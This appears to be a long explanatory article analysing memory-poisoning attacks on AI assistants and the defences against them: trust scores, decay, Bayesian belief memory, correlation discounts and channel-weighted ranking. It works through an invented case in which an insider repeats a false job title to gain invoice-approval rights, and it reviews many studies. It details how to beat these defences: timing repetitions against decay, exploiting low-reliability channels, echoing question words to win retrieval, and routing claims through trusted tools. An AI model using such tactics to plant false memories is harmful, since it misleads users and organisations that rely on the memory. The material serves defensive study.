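With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the memory layer, and the system rejected them all. Their scores averaged about 0.28, and none was above 0.4. Only two of the 23 counted as poisoned questions; the guard had probably stopped many other poisoned questions earlier. Since the system stored neither false nor honest entries, switching the memory off would have given a hospital the same protection.

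With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 candidates reached the memory layer. The system accepted 82 of them, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and rejected the other 69 with scores between 0.28 and 0.40. Of the 82 accepted entries, 54 were attacks and 28 were honest questions about the victim patient, so about two thirds of the resulting memory was poisoned.

The paper doesn't say how many of the rejected entries were attacks and how many were honest, but the totals allow an estimate. If each of the 101 poisoned questions produced one candidate entry, the other 50 candidates were honest. The system would then have accepted 54 of 101 attacks (53%) and 28 of 50 honest entries (56%), so using the score to separate them would have worked barely better than chance.

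Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the thresholds more carefully, but in the Gemini run no threshold can separate the accepted attacks from the accepted honest entries, because they all scored exactly 1.0. Any threshold from just above 0.40 up to 1.0 admits the same 82 entries, and a higher one admits none. The retrieval filter fails for the same reason, and it removed none of the 82 in a simulation with the 0.5 threshold.

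According to the paper, the score measured the model's confidence instead of the safety of the entry. The model believed false remarks that came with a reason, such as a reorganisation of the records, and then rated its own work highly. Using one model as both agent and guard probably made this worse, since a guard that finds the remark believable will also find the resulting program relevant. The size of this effect is unknown because the two runs changed the agent and the guard together. The paper suggests checking any claimed change of patient number against a database that users can't alter, which is the hospital's equivalent of Ruth's staff directory.

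A phrase list is no more reliable when the attacker knows about it. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that once the attacker adapted to a filter based on wording, the filter worked no better than no defence on any of the three models.

All the models in the hospital tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones could give quite different rates. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which tested another kind of memory attack on several generations of OpenAI and Google models, found GPT-5 more resistant than its predecessors but no steady improvement across generations. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent using the Letta memory system retrieved the poisoned entry in every later task when it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, but did what the attacker wanted in only 15.09% of them. On GPT-5.6-Luna, it retrieved the entry less often (72.21%) but did what the attacker wanted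 far more often (46.26%). The memory system also matters, so the hospital percentages are a poor guide to current products. The problem with the trust scores is less likely to depend on the model, because a new model can judge a fluent lie as plausible as an old one would if neither has anything to check it against.

### Why a repeated claim doesn't expire

The hospital tests provide little evidence about decay. The first run stored nothing that could age, and in the second every accepted entry started with the maximum trust score. Decay is a reasonable idea, since old information is more likely to be wrong and a lie told once should eventually drop out of use. Whether it also works against a lie told many times can be calculated.

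Suppose trust halves every 30 days. An entry with starting trust T₀ then has, after t days,

trust(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/30).

With T₀ = 1.0 and a retrieval threshold of 0.5, an entry's trust drops below the threshold after 30 days. If Ruth mentions her false job title every three weeks, and each mention creates a new entry or resets the old one's date, the claim never expires. Its trust falls only to 2^(−21/30) ≈ 0.62 before the next mention returns it to 1.0.

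If Ruth holds her twelve sessions three weeks apart, she asks for the invoice approval in the thirteenth session, on day 252. By then, a claim made only on day 0 would have a trust of about 0.003, while her repeated claim, last mentioned on day 231, would have 0.62.

For a half-life of h days and a threshold θ, the longest gap that keeps a claim in use is

h × log₂(T₀/θ).

With a 30-day half-life and a threshold of 0.5, trust takes 30 days to fall to the threshold if it starts at 1.0, about 25 days if it starts at 0.9 and about 20 days if it starts at 0.8. At 0.8, Ruth would have to mention her job slightly more often than every three weeks. With a ten-day half-life and a starting trust of 1.0, she would have to repeat the claim at least every ten days, which is easy for someone who uses the assistant at work every day.

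The same settings hurt honest users more, because people don't usually repeat facts like an allergy regularly. Someone who mentions an allergy once would lose that entry after 30 days, or after ten days with the shorter half-life. A one-year half-life would protect the allergy entry, but it would also keep Ruth's claim in use for a year after a single mention.

Designers could choose not to reset the date when a user repeats a claim. Ruth's title would then expire 30 days after she first mentioned it, but so would the title of a real finance lead who mentions her job every week. To tell the two apart, the system would have to reset the date only when another source confirms the claim.

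Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker who can use the agent at any time can plant the false entry just before the victim asks a question, so that it has no time to decay. Decay works best against a single false statement that nobody renews and that only matters long after it is stored, such as one from a web page the assistant read months ago.

### A vendor's risk score applied to Ruth

Security companies have begun to propose scores of their own. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes one for the security company Forcepoint, in which a high number means high risk. The score is a concept with a short demonstration program, and the article reports no detection rates. In the article's main example, a web page plants a fake travel agency in an assistant's memory, and the assistant later recommends the agency to a user whose flight has been cancelled.

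The proposed score has five signals. The table applies them to the stored entry "The user is the finance lead and may approve invoices".

| Signal | Points in the proposal | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the source | Low, medium or high risk, without points | Unclear, since the examples are pages, documents and work tools |
| Request to remember something or apply it in future | 30 | 0 |
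| Unfamiliar outside contact or company | 30 | 0 |
| Conflict with a stored entry | 40 | 0, or 40 if the memory lists her as a junior buyer |
| Change to a sensitive category, such as payment instructions | 20 | 20 if the system treats approval rights as one |

Ruth's total is 0 or 20 in most cases, and 60 at most. The fake travel agency in the article scores 70, which counts as high risk. Only the conflict signal could raise Ruth's total much.

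When the system finds a conflict, it holds the new entry and asks the user to confirm it. A field in each entry records whether the user has done so. This defence makes sense for the traveller, who is the victim and has never heard of the agency. But Ruth would answer yes, and the system would mark her claim as confirmed by the user. A colleague at her unlocked laptop could do the same. The field would add evidence only if someone other than the person making the claim, such as Ruth's manager, had to fill it in.

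The demonstration program uses a simpler scale. It adds 25 points for each of four groups of suspicious words found in an entry, and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the entry. It refuses to use any entry that scores 50 or more. Ruth's false entry contains none of the listed words, so it scores 25 before confirmation and 0 afterwards, and the program accepts it. An honest colleague's entry, "The user is authorized to pay vendor invoices", contains words from two groups. It scores 75 before the colleague confirms it and 50 afterwards, so the program still refuses it. The word groups are suited to detecting a web page that advertises a fake agency, but not to detecting false statements about a user's job. Faizan warns that the program is not production code.

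Faizan also proposes extensions, including a language model that judges the riskier entries and a second check when the assistant retrieves them. The language model would face the same difficulty as the guard in the hospital system. The second check could help if new information had arrived in the meantime, such as a message naming the real finance lead.

### What these defences cost when nobody attacks

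Almost everyone who talks to an assistant is honest, so even rare false alarms can affect more people than attacks do. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this effect by running four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations and 255 questions about them, with three runs of each setup. The memory system was mem0, and the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, handled memory, answers and checks.

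Two of the defences made no model calls. One searched each turn for eight known attack phrases, and the other blocked turns that didn't come from the user. Neither blocked anything, and the second couldn't have, because the system treated every turn as the user's. A third defence used the model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, worked like the retrieval stage of a trust score. For each question, it took the ten most similar memories and used the model to decide whether to trust or drop each one.

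| Defence | What it blocked or dropped | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Origin check | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Suspicion check on each turn | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 judged memories (2.2%) | 3.0% |

All four defences together added 4.5% to the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, which largely determine what it costs to run. None of the defences reduced the accuracy of the answers by a detectable amount. The reranker changed accuracy by +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +3.8, so the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points, but about two thirds of that arose because the reranker's setup and the setup it was compared with ran on different models.

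The accuracy figure doesn't show how often the reranker withheld information. Each question drew on ten memories, so with a drop rate of 2.2%, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. The reranker also repeated its mistakes because it judged a memory again each time a question retrieved it. On average, it dropped each memory it wrongly dropped 2.4 times.

An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases. Only two had content that justified dropping them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the assistant answered wrongly with the reranker but correctly without it. In the other 23, it managed without the missing memory. That is reassuring for questions about a conversation, where several memories may support the same answer, but less so for an allergy or a payment limit recorded only once.

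The defences' small effect on ordinary use doesn't show that they are worth having, because the study included no attacks. A filter that never reacts would also leave ordinary use unaffected, but it might not stop any attacks. Ruth's remark would probably get past the phrase search and certainly past the origin check. At the other extreme, the hospital score's first run kept out every false entry by storing nothing. A trust score therefore needs testing on both attacks and ordinary traffic with the same settings.

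Bhowmik suspects that the reranker made mistakes because it saw only a short stored sentence, without the question or the conversation it came from, and proposes giving it both. The added context might stop it from dropping harmless fragments, but it would use more tokens, and the study didn't test it.

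## Repeated claims against a memory that stores probabilities

The hospital score judged each entry on its own and then kept it or discarded it. A memory can also weigh everything it has received about the same fact, so that a stray false statement doesn't override a well-established true one. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh tested one such memory, Nous. For each fact, such as Ruth's job, Nous stores the possible values and a probability for each. *Belief Memory* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent whose connection to a service keeps timing out. The agent stores several possible causes with probabilities instead of concluding that the service has failed permanently.

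One lie should do less damage to a memory that stores probabilities than to a plain list of facts. Whether twelve lies succeed depends on how far each one moves the probabilities, which can be calculated by hand with a simple formula.

### What one statement does to the odds

Nous uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P_new(v) = L(v) × P_old(v) / Σ [L(u) × P_old(u)]

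Here v is one possible value, such as "finance lead", and the sum runs over all possible values u. The likelihood, L(v), is the probability of receiving this statement if v is the true value. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on the statement's reliability, r, which is how often statements of its kind are right. The value the statement names gets a likelihood of r, and the other values share the remaining 1 − r equally. Setting r to 0.9 assumes that such statements name the right job nine times in ten.

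When there are only two possible values, the odds (the ratio of one probability to the other) are easier to follow. Each statement multiplies the odds of the value it names by r / (1 − r), which is 9 for r = 0.9, 1.5 for r = 0.6 and 1 for r = 0.5.

### Five lies outvote four truths

Suppose the memory considers two jobs for Ruth, junior buyer and finance lead, and starts with even odds. Four true statements that she is a junior buyer, each with r = 0.9, raise the odds of that job to 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, or a probability of 0.9998. Ruth then starts claiming to be the finance lead. The figures below are calculated from the formula for this invented case and are not results from Singh's experiments.

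| Reliability of each false claim | Effect on the odds of the lie | Claims needed to overturn the truth | Odds after Ruth's twelve claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 9 | 5 | 43,046,721 to 1 for the lie |
| 0.8 | × 4 | 7 | 2,557 to 1 for the lie |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 22 | 51 to 1 for the truth |
| 0.55 | × 1.22 | 44 | 590 to 1 for the truth |
| 0.5 | × 1 | Never | 6,561 to 1 for the truth |

When true and false statements have the same reliability, the rule counts them, so five false statements outweigh four true ones. A lower reliability slows Ruth down, but only a value of 0.5 or less stops her.

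When a source's reliability r is below 0.5, repeating a false claim raises the probability that the memory assigns to the truth. At r = 0.2, each repetition multiplies the odds of the false claim by a quarter. This happens because, with two possible values, a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite of what it states. An attacker who understood this could state the opposite of the claim they wanted stored. Designers could prevent that by treating any reliability below 0.5 as 0.5, so that a distrusted source has no effect in either direction.

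In some probabilistic memories, every repeat of a claim raises its probability, however weak the repeat is as evidence. According to Singh, *Belief Memory* combines evidence with a rule called noisy-OR. In its basic form, this rule calculates the chance that at least one of n pieces of evidence is sound, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each is sound with probability p. Twelve claims at p = 0.2 give 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93.

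Nous also gradually forgets a fact that nobody mentions, as the probabilities of its possible values drift back towards equal. If the drift covers half the distance every 30 days, the 0.9998 for junior buyer falls to 0.75 after a month without a mention, which is odds of 3 to 1. A single false claim at r = 0.9 or 0.8 then overturns it, and at r = 0.6 it takes three. Singh's benchmark runs never triggered this forgetting, so its effect in practice is unknown.

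### More possible values make repetition stronger

Ruth could have many jobs other than these two. With n possible values, each wrong one gets a likelihood of (1 − r) / (n − 1), so a statement multiplies the odds of the value it names, against any other value, by

r × (n − 1) / (1 − r).

This multiplier is greater than 1 whenever r is greater than 1/n, so the break-even point is 0.5 for two values, 0.2 for five and 0.05 for twenty. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the same multiplier for an ideal reader of a source whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. The low threshold for twenty values makes sense because a source that picks the right job from twenty options 20% of the time does much better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time.

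The next table applies this to false claims from a web page with r = 0.2, against four true statements with r = 0.9. All values start with equal probability.

| Possible jobs | Break-even reliability | Effect of each false claim on its odds | Claims needed to overturn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | × 0.25 | Never |
| 5 | 0.20 | × 1 | Never |
| 6 | 0.17 | × 1.25 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | × 2.25 | 22 |
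| 20 | 0.05 | × 4.75 | 14 |

A rating of 0.2 is harmless for a yes-or-no fact but not for a job title. The list of possible values can also grow, because Nous adds each value the first time a statement mentions it. Someone who mentions several other jobs therefore lowers the break-even point for all of them. To keep a channel harmless, a designer has to set its reliability for the longest list it might be used with.

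### Twelve statements by one speaker are not twelve witnesses

Multiplying the odds once per statement is correct only if the statements are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the next more likely. That could be roughly true of statements from twelve people in different departments, but it is not true of Ruth's, because if she lied about her job in session three, she will almost certainly tell the same lie in session four.

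Suppose she always repeats whatever she said first. Once she has made the claim, the probability of hearing it again is 1 whether or not she is the finance lead, so each later statement multiplies the odds by 1/1 = 1. Starting from even odds with r = 0.9, twelve claims should leave the odds at 9 to 1, but the memory's rule multiplies the odds by 9 for each claim and gives 9¹², about 282 billion to 1.

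Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that the text of matching reports isn't enough to determine how likely they are to be right. If two sources are each right 70% of the time and one copies the other, the probability that their matching reports are right stays at 0.700. If the sources are independent, it rises to 0.845. A program that has only the reports can't distinguish these cases, so no rule based on the reports alone can be right in both. Bara cites work from 2002 by Olsson and by Bovens and Hartmann on when agreeing witnesses corroborate one another.

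Many cases lie between a copy and an independent witness. A common correction replaces the number of statements, n, with an effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two statements. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for outcomes that are either right or wrong. If each outcome has variance V, the variance of the total for n independent ones is nV. Correlation adds ρV for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which raises the total to nV × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of n correlated statements is therefore as uncertain as the average of n_eff independent ones.

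For Ruth's twelve claims at r = 0.9, starting from even odds, the correction gives these results:

| Correlation between claims | Effective number of claims | Limit, however often she repeats | Odds for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | None | 282 billion to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 | 284,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 460 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 15 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 |

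Correlated trials count as at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), at a correlation of only 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials both count as about ten. Weak correlation also makes one-sided results more common. In a calculation from *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), twelve observations are each equally likely to favour either side. Nine or more favour a given side 7.3% of the time if they are independent, 17.3% at a correlation of 0.10 and 29.3% at 0.30.

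The odds in the table are approximate. Bara proves that the correction is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors, equal variances and equal correlations. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes applying it to sources with a common origin, but does not claim that it is exact for them and has not yet estimated ρ from data. For yes-or-no reports, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The correction still slightly overcounts these reports, treating them as 1.88 independent reports instead of 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, and as 1.36 instead of 1.27 at 0.6.

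Even so, the discount would change the outcome for Ruth. If four different colleagues made the four true statements, those still count as four. At a correlation of 0.3, her claims can never count as more than 3.3, so she cannot outweigh the true statements if everyone is equally reliable. At 0.1, she needs seven claims instead of five. But if Ruth made the four true statements herself before she started lying, the same discount applies to them, and five claims are again enough.

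### The memory has to know who spoke

Bara measured how much overconfidence this mistake causes. A small language model read short documents about 300 fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, up to 32 times from the same document. A method that treated the estimates as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. They contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate and 26.3% of the time with 32. When the method accounted for the estimates coming from the same document, the ranges contained the true figure between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time.

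Merging similar entries is a poor substitute for knowing their source. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by how similar their text was. Changing how the reports presented the information altered the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.040. If Ruth mentions her job once when discussing a budget and again when discussing holidays, a program like this could count two sources.

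*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes tracing each entry to its original sources and treating two entries as independent only if they share no source. A summary and the message it summarises would then not count as independent. But the paper's examples of original sources include individual signed messages from a user, so the definition, read literally, makes Ruth's twelve messages twelve separate sources unless the operator groups them by speaker. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) avoids this by counting independent trusted parties instead of items. Nous would need an addition to use either approach, because its record of each change has fields for the time and the supporting text but not for the speaker.

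A simpler option is to instruct the language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on invented cases with a known exact answer. When reports shared a source label but their errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse because they ignored real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse on these cases, but it improved when the reports from each source were identical. Ruth's claims are nearly identical, so the instruction would probably help with them, provided the model's input shows that they are all hers.

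Discounting repetition can keep bad entries out of memory, but it can also leave many candidates for people to review. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) studied agents that save lessons from their own work. In a synthetic test, 59.7% of the entries stored because of frequent repetition should not have been stored. Considering counterevidence and whether the support was independent cut this to 4.0%. On 120 human-labelled candidates from real work, a similar policy got 3.2% wrong, but it sent 69.2% of the candidates to a person and stored only 44.8% of the good ones automatically. Sending every candidate whose support was not independent to a person was about as safe (3.3%) and needed less review (49.2%).

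### A new account has no earlier truth to outvote

The four true statements gave the memory evidence against the lie. A new account has no such evidence, so if the memory starts at even odds, Ruth's first claim with r = 0.9 gives the lie a probability of 0.9. Even with r = 0.55, her first claim makes the lie more likely than the true value. Correcting for correlation between her claims doesn't help, because she needs only one.

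The memory could start from how common the job is instead of from even odds. In a company with 200 employees and one finance lead, the odds that Ruth holds that job start at 1 to 199. If the memory treats her claims as independent, three claims with r = 0.9 still raise the odds to 729 to 199, or almost 4 to 1 in favor of the lie. If it treats them as copies of one claim, the odds stay at 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%, however often she repeats herself.

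That would stop Ruth, but the real finance lead's claim would also stay at 4% until someone else confirmed her job. Raising the reliability would help her and Ruth equally. At r = 0.999, one claim from either of them gives odds of about 5 to 1 in its favour.

### Confident wording earned high trust

All of this assumes that reliability is known, but a real memory needs a way to set it. Singh found that Bayes' rule brought no benefit on questions about long conversations when every statement had the same reliability. On 385 questions marked by a language model, Nous scored 69.6% with the rule and 72.5% when it kept only the newest value. These conversations rarely contained contradictions for the rule to resolve.

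Singh then used a language model to estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, so that "maybe" lowered it and "definitely" raised it. In invented scenarios with contradictions, where confident speakers were usually right, Nous identified the current value 100% of the time, while keeping the newest value was right 67% of the time. A language model that read all the original statements scored 90%. In another group of scenarios, where the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident, Nous scored 0% and keeping the newest value scored 42%.

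When Singh phrased false statements authoritatively, as an attacker could, they received an average reliability rating of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged phrasing. Singh wrote the statements and the program that rated them, so the test shows that wording can make such a program rate false statements as reliable, but not how often this would happen in a product.

Singh's remedy sets trust = min(provenance, content), so a statement's wording can lower its trust but never raise it above the ceiling set by its channel. To test the rule, Singh simulated a belief supported by four trusted statements, then added false statements through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 400 trials.

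| How the memory settles a conflict | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, reliability capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh removed the difference in trust between the channels, the attack succeeded 100% of the time again, so the protection came from the ceiling and not from Bayes' rule.

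According to Singh, the defence holds against any number of false statements when the ceiling is 0.5 or lower, and fails above about 0.55. The two-value formula gives a similar limit for this test. If the four true statements have r = 0.9, 50 false ones succeed when their r is above 0.544. With 500 false statements, the limit falls to 0.504, so a ceiling only slightly above 0.5 gives little protection against a patient attacker.

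These results come from simulated data, and what Singh calls an oracle assigned each source the right trust level. A real assistant would have to work out where each statement came from and how much to trust that source.

Even a perfect oracle wouldn't stop Ruth, because she writes on the user's own channel. Lowering that channel's ceiling from 0.9 to 0.5 would stop her, but the assistant would then also learn nothing from users about their diet or holidays. A more sensible design would set separate ceilings for different kinds of fact, since users are reliable about what they eat but not about what their employer allows them to approve.

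The cap also fails if false content reaches the memory through a trusted channel. When Singh passed the same false statements through a tool that the agent trusted, the attack success rate returned to 100%. It fell to 0% only when the statements kept the low rating of their original source, which requires software to track content through every step. Singh describes this tracking as necessary but has not built it. In a small coding assistant, a false claim about a project's database also failed when it came from the web but succeeded when it came through a trusted tool.

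Genuine corrections can also arrive through channels with low ratings. When a reliable source was given a ceiling of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where there were few conflicting statements and 21% where there was a lot of false information to correct. One possible reason is that, under the formula, a statement at 0.3 counts as evidence against its own claim when there are two possible values. Suppose Ruth really became finance lead and the news reached the assistant only through web pages. Each page that reported her promotion would then raise the stored probability that she was still a junior buyer.

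## Plain false statements in a test of long-term memory

Singh tested channel trust on simulated statements, with an oracle that always correctly identified which source deserved trust. Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack* tested it in Aegis, a released open-source memory store for AI agents, using long chat histories that other researchers had written to measure memory. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, and had a reason to present it favorably, but most of the results are unfavorable to Aegis.

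Aegis defends its memory at two points. A screen checks each new entry and can block it from being stored. Later, when a question arrives, a ranking formula gives extra weight to entries from trusted channels.

### The benchmark

In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about a user's past conversations and hid the answer to each among about 50 chat sessions, totaling roughly 115,000 tokens. Users mention the facts in passing. For example, a user who has bought a car asks for help with insurance without announcing the purchase, much as Ruth mentions her job while asking about a spreadsheet.

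The questions test whether an assistant can find a detail, combine details from several sessions, reason about dates, use the latest value when a fact has changed, and say when the history doesn't contain the answer. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time. The histories contain few conflicting statements, and nobody in them is trying to deceive the assistant.

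In August 2024, Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants on 97 of the questions, using much shorter histories. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o read the whole history at once. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on, and the other assistant, Coze, often failed to store facts that users mentioned indirectly. Both products may have improved since. An assistant that misses true facts mentioned indirectly will also miss some false ones, so a user who wants a false statement stored has a reason to repeat it.

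Karunanidhi loaded each history into Aegis word for word, storing each user message and its reply as one entry. No model consolidated the text. For each question, Aegis retrieved 15 entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those alone. With no attack, Claude correctly answered 86.0% of the 500 questions and 85.0% of the 120 questions chosen for the attack.

### Three false records for each question

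To build the attack, Karunanidhi gave a language model each question with its true answer. The model made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it. For example, one user in the benchmark has 20 Spotify playlists, but in a false record the assistant tells that user there are 15. The exchanges reuse the main words of the question, so a search by meaning ranks them highly. They contain no commands, and Karunanidhi didn't tune them against the search or the screen.

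These 360 records made up 1.2% of the stored content. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, or from 102 correct answers to 36.

False entries made up only 1.2% of the stored entries but 20.0% of the text retrieved for the model. Each question could draw only on its own history of about 250 entries, three of them false. The search returned 15 entries per question, and 20.0% of 15 is three, so it must have returned all three false entries almost every time. A false entry ranked first for every question.

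The search usually returned the true record as well. In a later run with the same kind of attack, it returned the evidence for 99.17% of the questions, but accuracy was only 0.3167. The model's main problem was therefore that it had two versions of the fact, with the false one stated three times. The effect of the repetition is unknown because every run used three false records per question.

A broader test suggests that Claude Sonnet 5's weakness is common among models. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 poisoning cases on ten models with no defence. The false content arrived through user messages, tool outputs or other agents. Depending on the model, 55% to 67% of responses matched what the attacker wanted, and GPT-5 had the highest rate.

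### What the screen was looking for

The Aegis screen has four stages:

1. Input validation checks length, structure and encoding.
2. A secrets detector looks for passwords, access keys, card numbers and personal data.
3. A set of rules looks for typical prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
4. A language model classifies entries that came from untrusted or unknown channels, that several agents share, or that the rules flagged.

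Karunanidhi tested the screen on two sets of prompt injections and on harmless sentences containing words that often trigger detectors. Direct injections address the model openly, while indirect ones appear in material that the agent reads during a task.

| Stages in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.620 | 0 |
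| 1 to 3 | 0.144 | 0.620 | 0.015 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.741 | 0.832 | 0.035 |

Most of the full screen's 0.832 detection rate on indirect attacks came from the secrets detector, which flagged strings that looked like credentials. The injection rules added nothing on these attacks. The paper's abstract pairs the 0.832 with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for the first three stages alone, and the full screen flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences. Two of the rival detectors each flagged 42.8% of the same sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone as a judge, also flagged 3.5% and caught more of the indirect attacks (0.932).

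The same screen refused 0 of the 360 false records. A record with the wrong number of playlists, for example, contains no credential or command, so there was nothing in it for any of the stages to detect. If the 360 outcomes were independent, zero refusals would rule out a true refusal rate above about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. If the three records for each question count as one, the limit is about 2.5%.

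A count of refusals may also leave out entries that the screen flagged but stored. According to Quantify Labs' product page, *Aegis Memory*, the default settings in May 2026 flagged suspected injections but still stored them, and left the language model classifier off. Karunanidhi doesn't state which settings the poisoning run used. A stricter setting might have refused a few records, although there is no obvious reason why a classifier that looks for injections would flag a playlist count.

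### Whether any screen could do better

Karunanidhi argues that the zero marks a limit of all screening that looks only at content. The record of 15 playlists is false for this user, but it would be true in the memory of another user who has 15. A screen that checks only the record must treat it the same way in both memories, so it will reject the record as often when it is true as when it is false.

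This reasoning is sound for any single sentence. Over many sentences, though, a screen can beat chance if the false ones tend to look different. A claim to have 50,000 playlists, for example, would stand out. The test records may also have had a recognisable style, since one model wrote all of them as short exchanges that echo a question. Karunanidhi didn't train a detector on them, so nobody knows whether one would have worked. An attacker could respond to such a detector by changing the style. The measured zero applies only to one screen, which was built to find commands and credentials. Karunanidhi acknowledges that the wider claim is supported by argument rather than measurement.

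Results on MPBench, a benchmark that Dash and colleagues built from 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples, seem at first to contradict that claim. PromptArmor, the best filter tested, caught 67.67% of all the attacks. It caught 42.50% of the attacks with no visible command, which is still much better than chance.

The MPBench attacks with no visible command still describe something dangerous. In one example, a document presents entering a password at an unfamiliar web address as standard office procedure. In another, an email states that the user wants authentication steps skipped. A filter can recognise the danger without knowing whether the statement is true, but a wrong number of playlists gives it no such clue because the error isn't dangerous in itself.

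The weaker filters show how much the choice of filter matters. DataFilter caught 23.00% of the attacks and flagged 53.33% of the harmless inputs, so an entry it flagged was less likely to be an attack than one it passed. Retraining helped CommandSans mainly by cutting its false alarm rate from 45.00% to 8.67%. After retraining, it caught 43.33% of the attacks with no visible command, about as many as PromptArmor.

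The limit on content screening therefore applies to false statements that an honest user could also have made. Ruth's claim is one of these, even though its subject is sensitive. A filter that flagged every entry about who may approve payments would flag the real finance lead's entry as well as Ruth's. It could identify claims that need a second source, but it couldn't identify which woman is lying.

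### How channel trust enters the ranking

Since the screen let everything through, the defence depended on the ranking. Aegis gives each entry a score and retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + three other terms

Similarity measures how close the entry is in meaning to the question. The other terms cover how useful the entry has been, its age and details of its origin. Trust depends only on the channel the entry came through, whereas the hospital score of Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues judged content. Trust is 0 for an untrusted channel, 0.5 for an unknown one, 0.7 for an internal one, 0.85 for a privileged one and 1.0 for the system itself. The weights wₛ and wₜ set how much similarity and trust count.

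In the test, the genuine conversations had the internal label and the false records had the untrusted one. If the other terms are equal, a false entry ranks above a true one when

wₛ × s_false > wₛ × s_true + wₜ × 0.7

where s_false and s_true are the two similarities. Subtracting wₛ × s_true from both sides and dividing by wₛ gives

s_false − s_true > 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, so the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. Channel trust can therefore offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false entries had gained 0.32 in similarity by echoing the question.

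As the formula predicts, the shipped ranking hardly helped. Accuracy was 0.317, compared with 0.300 when the trust weight was off, a difference of two questions in 120 that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). Karunanidhi admits choosing the weight by intuition, without doing this calculation first.

### What a stronger weight did

Trust can offset a gain of 0.32 only if wₜ is more than 0.32 / 0.7 ≈ 0.46 times wₛ. Karunanidhi set wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, a ratio of about 0.78, which raises the gain that trust can offset to 0.544.

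In the original test, only the false records were labelled untrusted, so the label alone was enough to identify them. Two further memories removed this advantage. In one, 18.7% of the content was honest text labelled untrusted, and about 94% of all the text with that label was honest. The other contained no false records, but the entries needed to answer the questions were labelled untrusted.

| Memory | Trust weight | Accuracy |
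|---|---|---|
| False records only are untrusted | Off | 0.300 |
| False records only are untrusted | 0.15 | 0.317 |
| False records only are untrusted | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| False records and much honest text are untrusted | Off | 0.3167 |
| False records and much honest text are untrusted | 0.35 | 0.7000 |
| No false records, needed evidence is untrusted | Off | 0.8583 |
| No false records, needed evidence is untrusted | 0.35 | 0.0417 |

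The rise to 0.7000 shows that the weight can work even when the label poorly identifies who is lying. But none of the honest text labelled untrusted in that memory was needed for an answer. Ranking it lower also reduced distractions, so Karunanidhi treats 0.7000 as an upper bound.

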